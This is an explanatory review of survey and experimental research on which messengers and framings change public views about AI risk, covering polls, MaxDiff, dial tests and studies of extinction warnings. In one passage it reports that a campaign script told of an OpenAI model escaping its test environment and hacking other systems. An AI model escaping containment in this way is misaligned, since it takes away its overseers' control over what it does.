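# Evidence on which messengers and frames shift views on AI risk

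## How messages about AI risk are tested

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) range from the loss of office jobs to human extinction. Campaigners, pollsters and academics have tested many of these warnings on samples of the public to learn which ones people believe, which ones they act on and how much the speaker matters. The best-known warning dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

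Interest in testing messages about AI risk is mostly practical. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that politicians respond to public pressure on issues that voters rank high, while officials and lobbyists decide the rest. If so, a campaign needs to know which warning will make people care enough to press for action.

### The parts of a message

The 2023 statement illustrates the parts of a message. The messenger is the person or institution to whom the audience attributes the message, in this case a long list of scientists and company heads. The frame is the aspect of AI risk that the message puts first, in this case existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The statement's degree of alarm is very high, but its concreteness is low because it doesn't describe any event or explain how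 extinction would happen. The policy request is also vague, since the signatories want the risk to be a global priority but don't name a law.

Most real messages differ from one another in several of these parts at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference affected the result. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservatives found a July 2026 script unconvincing when it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. For August, the firm replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and the new script was much more persuasive. But the rewrite changed the messenger, made the message more concrete and added an open admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, and any of these changes could have helped.

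### What a study can measure

Saying that a message "worked" can mean at least six things. It may have changed concern, which is how worried a person feels, or belief in a risk, which is how probable or possible the person thinks the harm is. These can differ, since someone may think extinction very unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. Belief can also be divided further. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) first asked what AI "will cause or be capable of causing", realised that this might mix up likelihood and impact, and asked about the two separately in later studies.

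Policy support is agreement with a law or other government measure. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, and pollsters often measure it by asking people what matters to their vote. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) found that 84% of registered US voters called the economy very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections. Vote choice, the candidate or party a person picks, is harder to shift because voters weigh AI against everything else the candidates and parties offer. Mobilisation is going from holding a view to acting on it, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

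A message can raise support for political intervention without measurably raising people's willingness to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some of them read an invented politician's statement predicting that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, compared with people who read nothing, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a related petition. Stated willingness also overstates action, since about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign but only about 3% went to the petition website and did so. The researchers could not link those signatures to the statement each person had read, so their test of mobilisation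 relies on what people said they would do.

### Polls, MaxDiff and dial tests

An opinion poll is the simplest design. The pollster asks a sample of people the same questions, weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, and reports percentages. The better polls use a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited by chance, whereas many cheaper ones fill quotas with volunteers from commercial panels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, repeating a core of questions. A poll like this shows what people think and, when repeated, whether opinion is changing, but it cannot show that a message caused the change, because many other things happened between the surveys.

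Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, compares messages with each other. In October 2025, Trippenbach, who works at the Seismic Foundation, a campaigning organization, and colleagues used it to test 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages each time.

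The simplest way to score the answers is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose that a pollster asks 200 people to choose among the same four messages, all invented here, once each.

| Message | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Times shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes scams harder to spot | 90 | 20 | 200 | +0.35 |
| AI companies collect private data | 70 | 30 | 200 | +0.20 |
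| Data centres push up power bills | 25 | 60 | 200 | −0.175 |
| Pupils let AI do their homework | 15 | 90 | 200 | −0.375 |

The score runs from −1, for a message that everyone always rejects, to +1. Market researchers usually prefer a statistical model that also accounts for which messages competed in each set, but the simple count is nearly as accurate. Orme (2009), in *MaxDiff Analysis*, used both methods to predict choices he had held back from a real survey of 287 people. The model predicted 64.2% of them correctly and the count 63.0%, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

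The four scores in the table would add up to zero whatever the 200 people had chosen. Each answer contains one "best" and one "worst", so the pluses and minuses cancel, and the average score must be zero if all messages appear equally often. The scores therefore don't measure how persuasive the messages are as a set. A town where all four messages alarm people and a town where all four bore them would produce the same table if both put the messages in the same order. A message with a negative score was chosen as worst more often than as best, but it may still change minds.

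Sawtooth Software's *Anchored MaxDiff* describes a partial remedy. The pollster adds a second question below each set, asking whether all, some or none of the items matter to the respondent. The answers separate the items that matter from those that do not. But the added question also brings back a problem that ordinary MaxDiff avoids, because some people say yes to nearly everything.

A dial test measures how people react to a single message from moment to moment. A researcher gathers a small group and plays a video or reads out a script, while each participant turns a dial up or down according to their reaction. A discussion usually follows. The readings form a line that rises and falls over the course of the message, so a campaign can find the sentence where it loses its audience. In Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide*, a study of an advertisement unrelated to AI, one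 passage divided opinion among both supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement and other voters, and briefly slowed the ad's momentum. Engagious ran its AI tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, then rewrote the weak passages and ran new dial tests. Its summary omits the size of the groups, the dial scores and what the dial measured. Even with those figures, the tests would not show what a wider population thinks a week later, because a dial test records only how a few people feel while they listen.

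### Designs that look for change

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's views by asking them the same questions before and after they receive it. Kestin and Soares did this at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the talk, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him on stage. About 180 people came, and the before and after answers of 89 could be matched. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 whose answers changed, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

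This design has the advantage of tracking changes in individuals' answers, but it lacks a control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Some of the rise may come from the talk and some from a wish to give the answer that seemed expected, a pressure that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had also chosen to attend a lecture on AI and extinction, so their reactions are a poor guide to other people's.

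In a randomised survey experiment, researchers assign each participant by chance to a message or to a control group, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, and any news that breaks during the survey reaches all of them. Researchers can therefore attribute differences in their answers to the message. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments of this kind in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read headlines about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

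The result of such an experiment is a treatment effect, the average difference in an outcome between the people who saw a message and the control group. Suppose 1,000 people read a message about scams and 1,000 read nothing, and 58% of the readers and 52% of the control group then support a new safety law. The treatment effect is 6 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is a little over four points either way, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. With only 200 people in each group, the margin would be nearly ten points, and the same six-point difference could be due to chance. If the effect is reliably negative, the message has moved people away from the view it argues for, which researchers call backfire.

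A treatment effect of zero means that a message didn't change support, whereas MaxDiff scores only show how messages compare with each other. If a campaign tested all four messages from the table in an experiment, every one of them might raise support, or none might. The homework message, last in the table, could have the largest effect, because people are not always good judges of what will persuade them. Each extra message in an experiment needs its own group of several hundred people or more, which is one reason campaigns with many drafts to sort so often start with MaxDiff.

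### Who pays for the tests

Academics such as Hoes and Gilardi generally publish their full method and often register their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results they like. Safety campaigns want to know how to win support for regulation. Party pollsters want to win elections and tend to share their findings only with clients. Groups friendly to the AI industry look for messages that make people hopeful about the technology or wary of new rules. Some firms test messages for hire. One is Engagious, which runs a series of monthly focus groups called the *Swing Voter Project* and describes itself on the project's web page as a specialist in testing business and issue-advocacy messages.

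A sponsor can tilt a poll's result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% expected it to be more harmful. The first result makes the public look strongly opposed to rapid development and the second makes it look divided, but the same person could expect AI to be more helpful and still want it developed slowly under heavy regulation.

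The sponsor of a message test also writes the competing messages. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script against its pro-safety script and concluded that the optimistic one was full of weak arguments. The optimists' case may be weak, or optimists might have written a better script themselves.

### How much room a message has

Most Americans are already worried about AI. In February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October put the figure at 64%, and about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If 80% of people already hold a view, a message can win over at most the other 20%, but it can also strengthen the view among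 those who hold it. At the Harvard talk, agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

There is far more room to raise the salience of AI. In an AP-NORC survey shortly before the November 2026 elections, voters put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI among their concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Action has the most room to grow, judging by the 3% who signed a petition in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. But people can be hard to move even when there is room to grow. In that experiment, the statement that raised demand for government intervention had no measurable effect on people's readiness to sign.

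## Who is trusted to speak about AI, and whether changing the speaker matters

In polls, Americans rank scientists among the people they trust most on AI and the heads of AI companies among those they trust least. For the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, the pollster asked 2,000 adults whose guidance they trusted most on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists university AI researchers and international bodies as the most trusted, followed by AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, and reports that one in five respondents trusted nobody.

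The people who trusted no one for guidance on AI safety were a mixed group. They included 35% of people who had never used AI, 31% of Republican women and 29% of conservatives, but also 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 26% of those who did best on questions about what AI can already do. Distrust was common even among the very concerned, whom a campaign for stricter rules would normally count as natural supporters.

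The survey also found that people mostly learn about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators, so a university researcher's warning tends to reach the public through someone else, often a reporter, whom the audience may trust much less.

Other pollsters ask whom people trust to make decisions about AI. Morning Consult interviewed 1,501 adults in May 2026, and 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% trusted them "not at all". The 13% is not comparable with the scientists' 54%, which also includes people who answered "some". The Washington AI Network, a forum for government, business and researchers,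 presented the poll at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are unlikely to have wanted a result showing so little trust in AI executives.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September, 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none.

Voters already showed this distrust in July 2023, when 82% told YouGov they didn't trust tech executives to regulate AI, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported. YouGov ran the poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The lower share who now have little or no trust in AI leaders, 74%, doesn't show that trust has recovered, because the earlier question was about regulating AI and the later one was about trust in general. A person could easily oppose letting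 executives write the rules and still believe them when they say their product is dangerous.

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They found that Republicans and Democrats differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but did not report the size of the gap. The parties barely differ on AI's risk to society, which 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats put in the top two of five categories.

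Attitudes to science also correlate with attitudes to AI. Eom and colleagues scored people on an index that combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a say in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Among high scorers, 37% expected AI to be highly beneficial to society, compared with 18% of low scorers. The gap in perceived risk was much smaller, at 48% for high scorers and 53% for low scorers. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) also found that trust in science is one of the traits associated with Americans' level of concern about AI. So the people most inclined to listen to a scientist are more hopeful about AI than others, and nearly as worried.

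### Why a trusted speaker may not persuade

Trust ratings measure how people feel about a type of speaker, apart from any particular message. They may not predict how people will respond when that speaker makes an argument. Some listeners who trust the speaker will already agree, so their views won't need to change. Others will accept the argument despite distrusting the speaker, because the evidence is good. Trust can also result from agreement, since people tend to think well of those who share their opinions.

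In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a risk that the heads of several AI companies have publicly acknowledged. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, so at least 47% must have shared the concern while distrusting the leaders.

To find out whether a speaker persuades, researchers need a randomised experiment that keeps the words the same and changes only the name that goes with them. The effect of the messenger is then the difference between two treatment effects:

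messenger effect = (effect of the message from speaker A) − (effect of the same message from speaker B)

Suppose a warning raises support for a safety law by 6 percentage points when it comes from a scientist and by 5 points when it comes from an executive. The messenger effect is 1 point, even if twice as many people say they trust scientists.

Psychologists do have reasons to expect the speaker to matter. Brown (2020), in *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, an undergraduate thesis at Mississippi State University, reviews the research on what makes a source credible. Credibility depends on whether the audience believes the speaker knows the subject (expertise) and will be honest about it (trustworthiness). The public may credit the head of an AI company with plenty of expertise but very little trustworthiness.

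Audiences are also more open to speakers they like, including those who resemble them in background, beliefs or experience. One study that Brown cites found that readers trusted a journalist more if the journalist shared their views on unrelated issues. Another found that a threatening message feels less threatening when it comes from someone similar to the audience, which might make people more willing to listen to a warning about AI.

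In theory, how much the speaker matters depends on how hard the audience is thinking. People with little interest in a subject accept or reject a message according to who delivers it. People who care about the subject and have time to consider it judge the argument itself and treat the speaker's standing as one more piece of evidence. For people between these two groups, a credible or familiar speaker can be a reason to pay attention to the argument. Most voters rank AI well below the economy, so this theory predicts that many of them will judge messages about AI by who delivers them.

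Speakers can also gain credibility by saying something that harms their own interests, because listeners can't easily dismiss it as self-serving. The heads of AI companies should therefore be unusually persuasive when they warn about AI, since their warnings invite regulation of their own products, but only if the audience sees the warnings as against the companies' interests. People who suspect hype take them as advertising for a very powerful product, and the conservatives in Engagious' dial tests were unmoved by the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei. Brown also cites a 2019 study by Ahn and colleagues, from research on advertising and persuasion, for the point that a message changes attitudes only if the speaker would plausibly say it. When an executive calls for limits on his own company, the surprise could thus help or hurt his case.

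### The same message from a scientist and from the news

The clearest test of speakers on an AI topic concerns the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 2,142 after excluding those who rushed or paid no attention. They randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 430.

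A control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could save a great deal of energy, including an estimate that it would cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two groups read that AI consumes a great deal of energy, and that adding it to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

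Each text had two versions. One credited a scientific study or a scientist and linked to a journal, and the other credited a news article and linked to a news site. The figures and the rest of the wording were identical.

Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows the control group's average for four of the outcomes and how far each message moved people from it.

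| Outcome | Control average | Good news, scientist | Good news, news article | Bad news, scientist | Bad news, news article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

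The content of the message changed beliefs about the environment a lot, but the speaker made almost no difference. Good news raised the average by about 20 points and bad news lowered it by nearly 30. The scientist's version was less effective than the news article's by 0.3 points for the good news and 2.1 points for the bad news. Each of the four estimates has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so gaps this small could easily be chance.

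The results on regulation also don't show that the messenger mattered. Bad news from a scientist raised support for stricter rules by 7.6 points, which was statistically significant, while the same news from an article raised it by 3.3 points, which was not. But one effect being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ, and the gap of about four points between them is well within the margin of error.

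Only one outcome showed a significant difference between the speakers. Good news from a scientist increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge over a traditional one by 9 points more than good news from an article did. Brodeur and colleagues measured 14 outcomes and used two kinds of news, so one or two such differences would be expected by chance. They write at one point in their discussion that the messenger generally makes a difference, but this contradicts their results and abstract, and a "not" is probably missing.

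Before reading anything, the participants had also rated their trust in different sources. In the control group, trust averaged 74 out of 100 for information from scientists and 47 for the news media. The two sources were almost equally persuasive despite this gap of nearly 28 points. This is the most direct evidence on an AI topic that trust ratings are a poor guide to who will change minds.

This evidence still covers only a narrow case. The two speakers were anonymous, neither had an obvious stake in the subject, and many readers probably assumed that the news article was reporting scientists' work. The texts were full of figures, and the readers were earning money for paying attention. According to the theory of credibility, people in these conditions judge the argument instead of relying on who is speaking. Someone scrolling past a headline might respond more to the speaker. Brodeur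 and colleagues also planned to check whether people who trust scientists responded more strongly to the scientist's version, but left that analysis for later work.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment on topics closer to AI risk. In a representative American survey, they varied both the content and the source of messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job automation and the social effects of language models. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results.

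### Famous quotations without the names

Another study, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. The institute has campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops US states from regulating AI. Respondents saw five statements that well-known people had made about AI, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed with each.

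| Who said it (hidden from respondents) | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgement and respect for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
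| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names to keep feelings about the speakers out of the answers. Respondents didn't know that they were reading the Pope, so his standing cannot have contributed to the 60%. The test measures which words people like, so it can't show whether Americans trust the Pope on AI or distrust Andreessen.

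The statements also differ in how much a reader has to accept to agree with them. Few people would object to engineers having moral judgement, and agreeing with the Pope's sentence doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. Andreessen's statement makes several strong claims, and a reader could reject it because of any of them. Almost as many people disagreed with it (31%) as agreed. The institute picked one statement from each man, and a more modest one from Andreessen might have won more agreement.

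When voters saw Altman's statement without his name, 38% agreed and only 18% disagreed. About three-quarters of people in the same country have little or no trust in leaders like him, but his name might have lowered agreement a lot or hardly at all. To find out, researchers would have to show the statement to some people with his name, to others with no name, and perhaps to others with the name of a scientist who had said much the same.

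### An analogy from climate research

Researchers have studied climate messages for much longer than AI messages. Their results offer a loose analogy for AI, because climate divides Americans by party and AI so far does not. According to Brown, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in belief in climate change grew from 17 percentage points in 2000 to 61 points in 2019.

Brown ran an experiment on people who were sceptical about climate change. They read a message from either an academic or scientist, or a practitioner, meaning someone whose knowledge comes from working in a relevant job. The message linked climate change to immigration or to national security, or explained the science. A comparison group read nothing. Practitioners were significantly better than academics and scientists at persuading the sceptics to believe in climate change and express concern about it. The theme of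 the message had no significant effect.

In this study the speaker mattered and the content didn't, which is the reverse of what Brodeur and colleagues found. An undergraduate thesis is weak evidence, and the result needs repeating. But both findings can be true, because the participants differed. Brown's participants rejected mainstream climate science and may have seen a scientist as an opponent, whereas those in the study of AI and energy mostly trusted scientists and had no strong reason to reject either source. If this explanation is right, changing the speaker helps when the audience distrusts the usual one.

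In a third experiment, Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019) asked people to choose between a heat pump and a traditional boiler after advice from a neighbour, a government agency, a utility company or an industry expert. As Brown summarises it, the adviser's identity had little influence on the choice, but it mattered whether the advice was about money or the environment. Participants had to imagine the conversation, and Brown suspects that this weakened the effect of the adviser.

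If distrust of the usual speaker makes a change worthwhile, two comparisons look promising for AI. One is between a company executive and almost anyone else, because so few people trust executives. The other is between a scientist and a practitioner when the audience is conservative, because trust in scientists differs by party. The experiment on AI and energy tested neither comparison.

### The evidence on each kind of messenger

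No published experiment appears to have compared scientists, parents, veterans, religious leaders and technologists as messengers on AI risk. The evidence on each group is very uneven.

Scientists lead the polls on who is trusted to speak about AI, but they did no better than a news article in the one experiment that isolated their effect. Americans also seem to want a debate about AI to cover more than science. When Eom and colleagues asked Americans how to divide future public debate on AI policy, respondents gave 57% of it to science and 42% to the public's values, on which scientists have no special authority.

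Several studies featured technologists but did not isolate the effect of the speaker. *Paper Summary*, an account of surveys on extinction warnings in the United States and the Netherlands, lists videos featuring Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the items participants watched. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were randomly assigned to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that left out existential risk. In both studies, each speaker had his own message, so any difference in reactions could be due to the speaker or the message.

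Nate Soares's talk at Harvard raised its audience's estimates of the risk, but because he was the only speaker, the result also doesn't show how much the speaker mattered. Someone else with the same slides might have raised the estimates as much, or much less. Kestin and Soares found that people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

Some people do trust AI executives. When Morning Consult asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose an AI company's chief executive and 40% were unsure. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, the executive led by 44% to 34%, according to the Washington AI Network. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. An executive's warning might therefore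 work best on frequent users and on people who know little about AI, both of whom other messengers may find hard to alarm, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The only evidence on religious leaders is one sentence by the Pope, which people liked without knowing it was his. This suggests that moral language about AI has wide appeal. We don't know whether it would appeal more coming from a priest or pastor, or whether a pope's name would help among Protestants or people with no religion.

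The evidence on parents is only indirect. When Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted AI or another source more, 61% chose close friends and family and 16% chose AI, almost as large a margin as doctors had. The question was about trust in an AI's answers, not about warnings, but it shows how much weight people give to those they know. The research on similarity suggests that a mother's warning about chatbots would work well on other parents. But a mother in an advertisement is a stranger, and viewers may not trust her as much as a friend.

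Campaigners who want to reach conservatives often think of veterans and military leaders, but no experiment on AI seems to have tested them as messengers. A retired officer who has worked with automated weapons would count as a practitioner in Brown's sense, which is a weak reason for optimism. The officer's expertise might not extend from weapons to other subjects, such as jobs or children.

One obstacle to a proper comparison is the number of participants it requires. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small. Differences between speakers may well be smaller. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a test of five messengers and a control group would need about 9,500 participants for a single message.

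### Whether "nerdy" male messengers put people off

Most public warnings about AI have come from white men with technical backgrounds, and some people who work on AI safety worry that this leads others to conclude that AI risk is not a concern for people like themselves. The idea fits the research on similarity. It would also be easy to act on, since a campaign can find new spokespeople more readily than new arguments.

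Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has repeatedly surveyed the American public about AI, replied that the available evidence goes against the idea that male messengers put women off. If they did, women should be less worried about AI than men, but in its surveys women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development, support regulation and expect harm from AI.

Other surveys also found differences between women's and men's views on AI. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories. In Bryson Gillette's survey, an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men.

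The fact that women are more worried about AI than men is a good answer to the claim that male messengers have left women unconcerned, but it doesn't settle whether different messengers would do better. Women's greater worry may have nothing to do with who has been speaking, and they might be more worried still if they had heard the same warnings from other women. Many people may also have formed their views without noticing who the leading voices on AI risk are. And "people like me" covers more than sex, since a farmer or a nurse may feel as distant from a female computer scientist as from a male one.

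Rethink Priorities said this would be fairly simple to test in an experiment. Researchers could show people the same warning from different speakers, each identified by name, photograph and occupation, and check whether women, non-white respondents or people without a degree respond more to speakers who resemble them. Republican women would be especially useful to include because 31% of them trust nobody on AI safety.

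## Whether warnings of extinction change what people believe

When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between messages about AI, extinction was the lowest-ranked theme. But people can dislike a message and still come to believe it, so several researchers have measured whether warnings of extinction make people think extinction is more likely. Some have also tested whether these warnings make people care less about the harm that AI already does.

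### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi call this side effect the distraction hypothesis. Many critics of extinction warnings put it forward in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi cite, among others, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who argued in *Scientific American* that talk of extinction draws attention away from demonstrated harms. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies, presumably because rules about imagined future machines would cost them less than rules about the products they sell now.

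The argument is about both individuals and institutions. A person who has just read about extinction may come to see biased hiring software as trivial. A newspaper or a parliament may also spend time on extinction that it would otherwise have spent on hiring software. An experiment on readers can test only the effect on individuals.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on Hoes and Gilardi's results, gives a reason to expect the opposite effect on individuals. It argues that explaining one way in which a thing is frightening doesn't normally make its other dangers less frightening, so worries about AI usually add up rather than replace each other.

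### Three experiments with headlines

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, each group except the control group read five headlines and their opening passages on one topic: AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, the samples were balanced by ideology and gender, and nobody could take part twice.

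Participants rated how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also applied a stricter test that corrects for this.

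The table shows how far the existential headlines moved average ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
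| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one step and the rest had not changed their rating. But the capability question covered both what AI will do and what it could do, so a reader who gave a higher rating may have meant that extinction was probable, or only that it was possible.

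If extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, and only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This could be a real contrast effect, since misinformation may look minor next to the end of humanity. The same rating rose slightly in Study 3, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement, rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind as in Study 2. The published figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether the fall in Study 2 came from them.

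### Whether people worry more about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. In Study 3, participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm less likely. They rated the impact of both about equally.

These ratings measure belief, not worry. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that people may simply see extinction as less likely than something that has already happened, which is reasonable.

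The equal ratings for impact are odd, because few people can think that misinformation would matter as much as human extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference, since a respondent who gives job losses a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. Some respondents may also have rated extinction low because they found it hard to take seriously.

### Limited space in the press and in politics

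People who read a headline about extinction can still worry about fraud, but editors have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so they have to choose which harms to focus on. If news coverage of extinction reduced coverage of other harms, an experiment that shows everyone a fixed set of headlines would miss this effect.

Comparing people in the experiments who read about extinction with those who read about present harms comes closer to showing what would happen if newspapers replaced stories about present harms with stories about extinction. According to the same commentary, the published charts show that the existential headlines raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as the headlines about those risks did. That would be reassuring, but most of the increases in the table are too uncertain to rely on.

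Policy in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, gives mixed evidence. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. Nobody knows what either agenda would have looked like without the extinction warnings.

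*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like portrayals of AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from present risks. It leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes also limited her claim, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

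People with a strong stake in the argument may differ from survey participants. A reader who commented on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* had seen committed people on both sides dismiss the other side's concerns, and suspected that the result held mainly for people who know the subject superficially. The experiments can't settle this, because reading five headlines would not turn a casual reader into a partisan.

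### Before and after a video or an article

Earlier studies of extinction warnings were smaller and had no control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, published its first in 2023, based on ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants named and ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then watched a video or read an article about the danger and answered the same questions again.

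The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, and women and people with a bachelor's degree changed their answers more than others. The Observatory also found that, on average, 40% of people ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the video or article.

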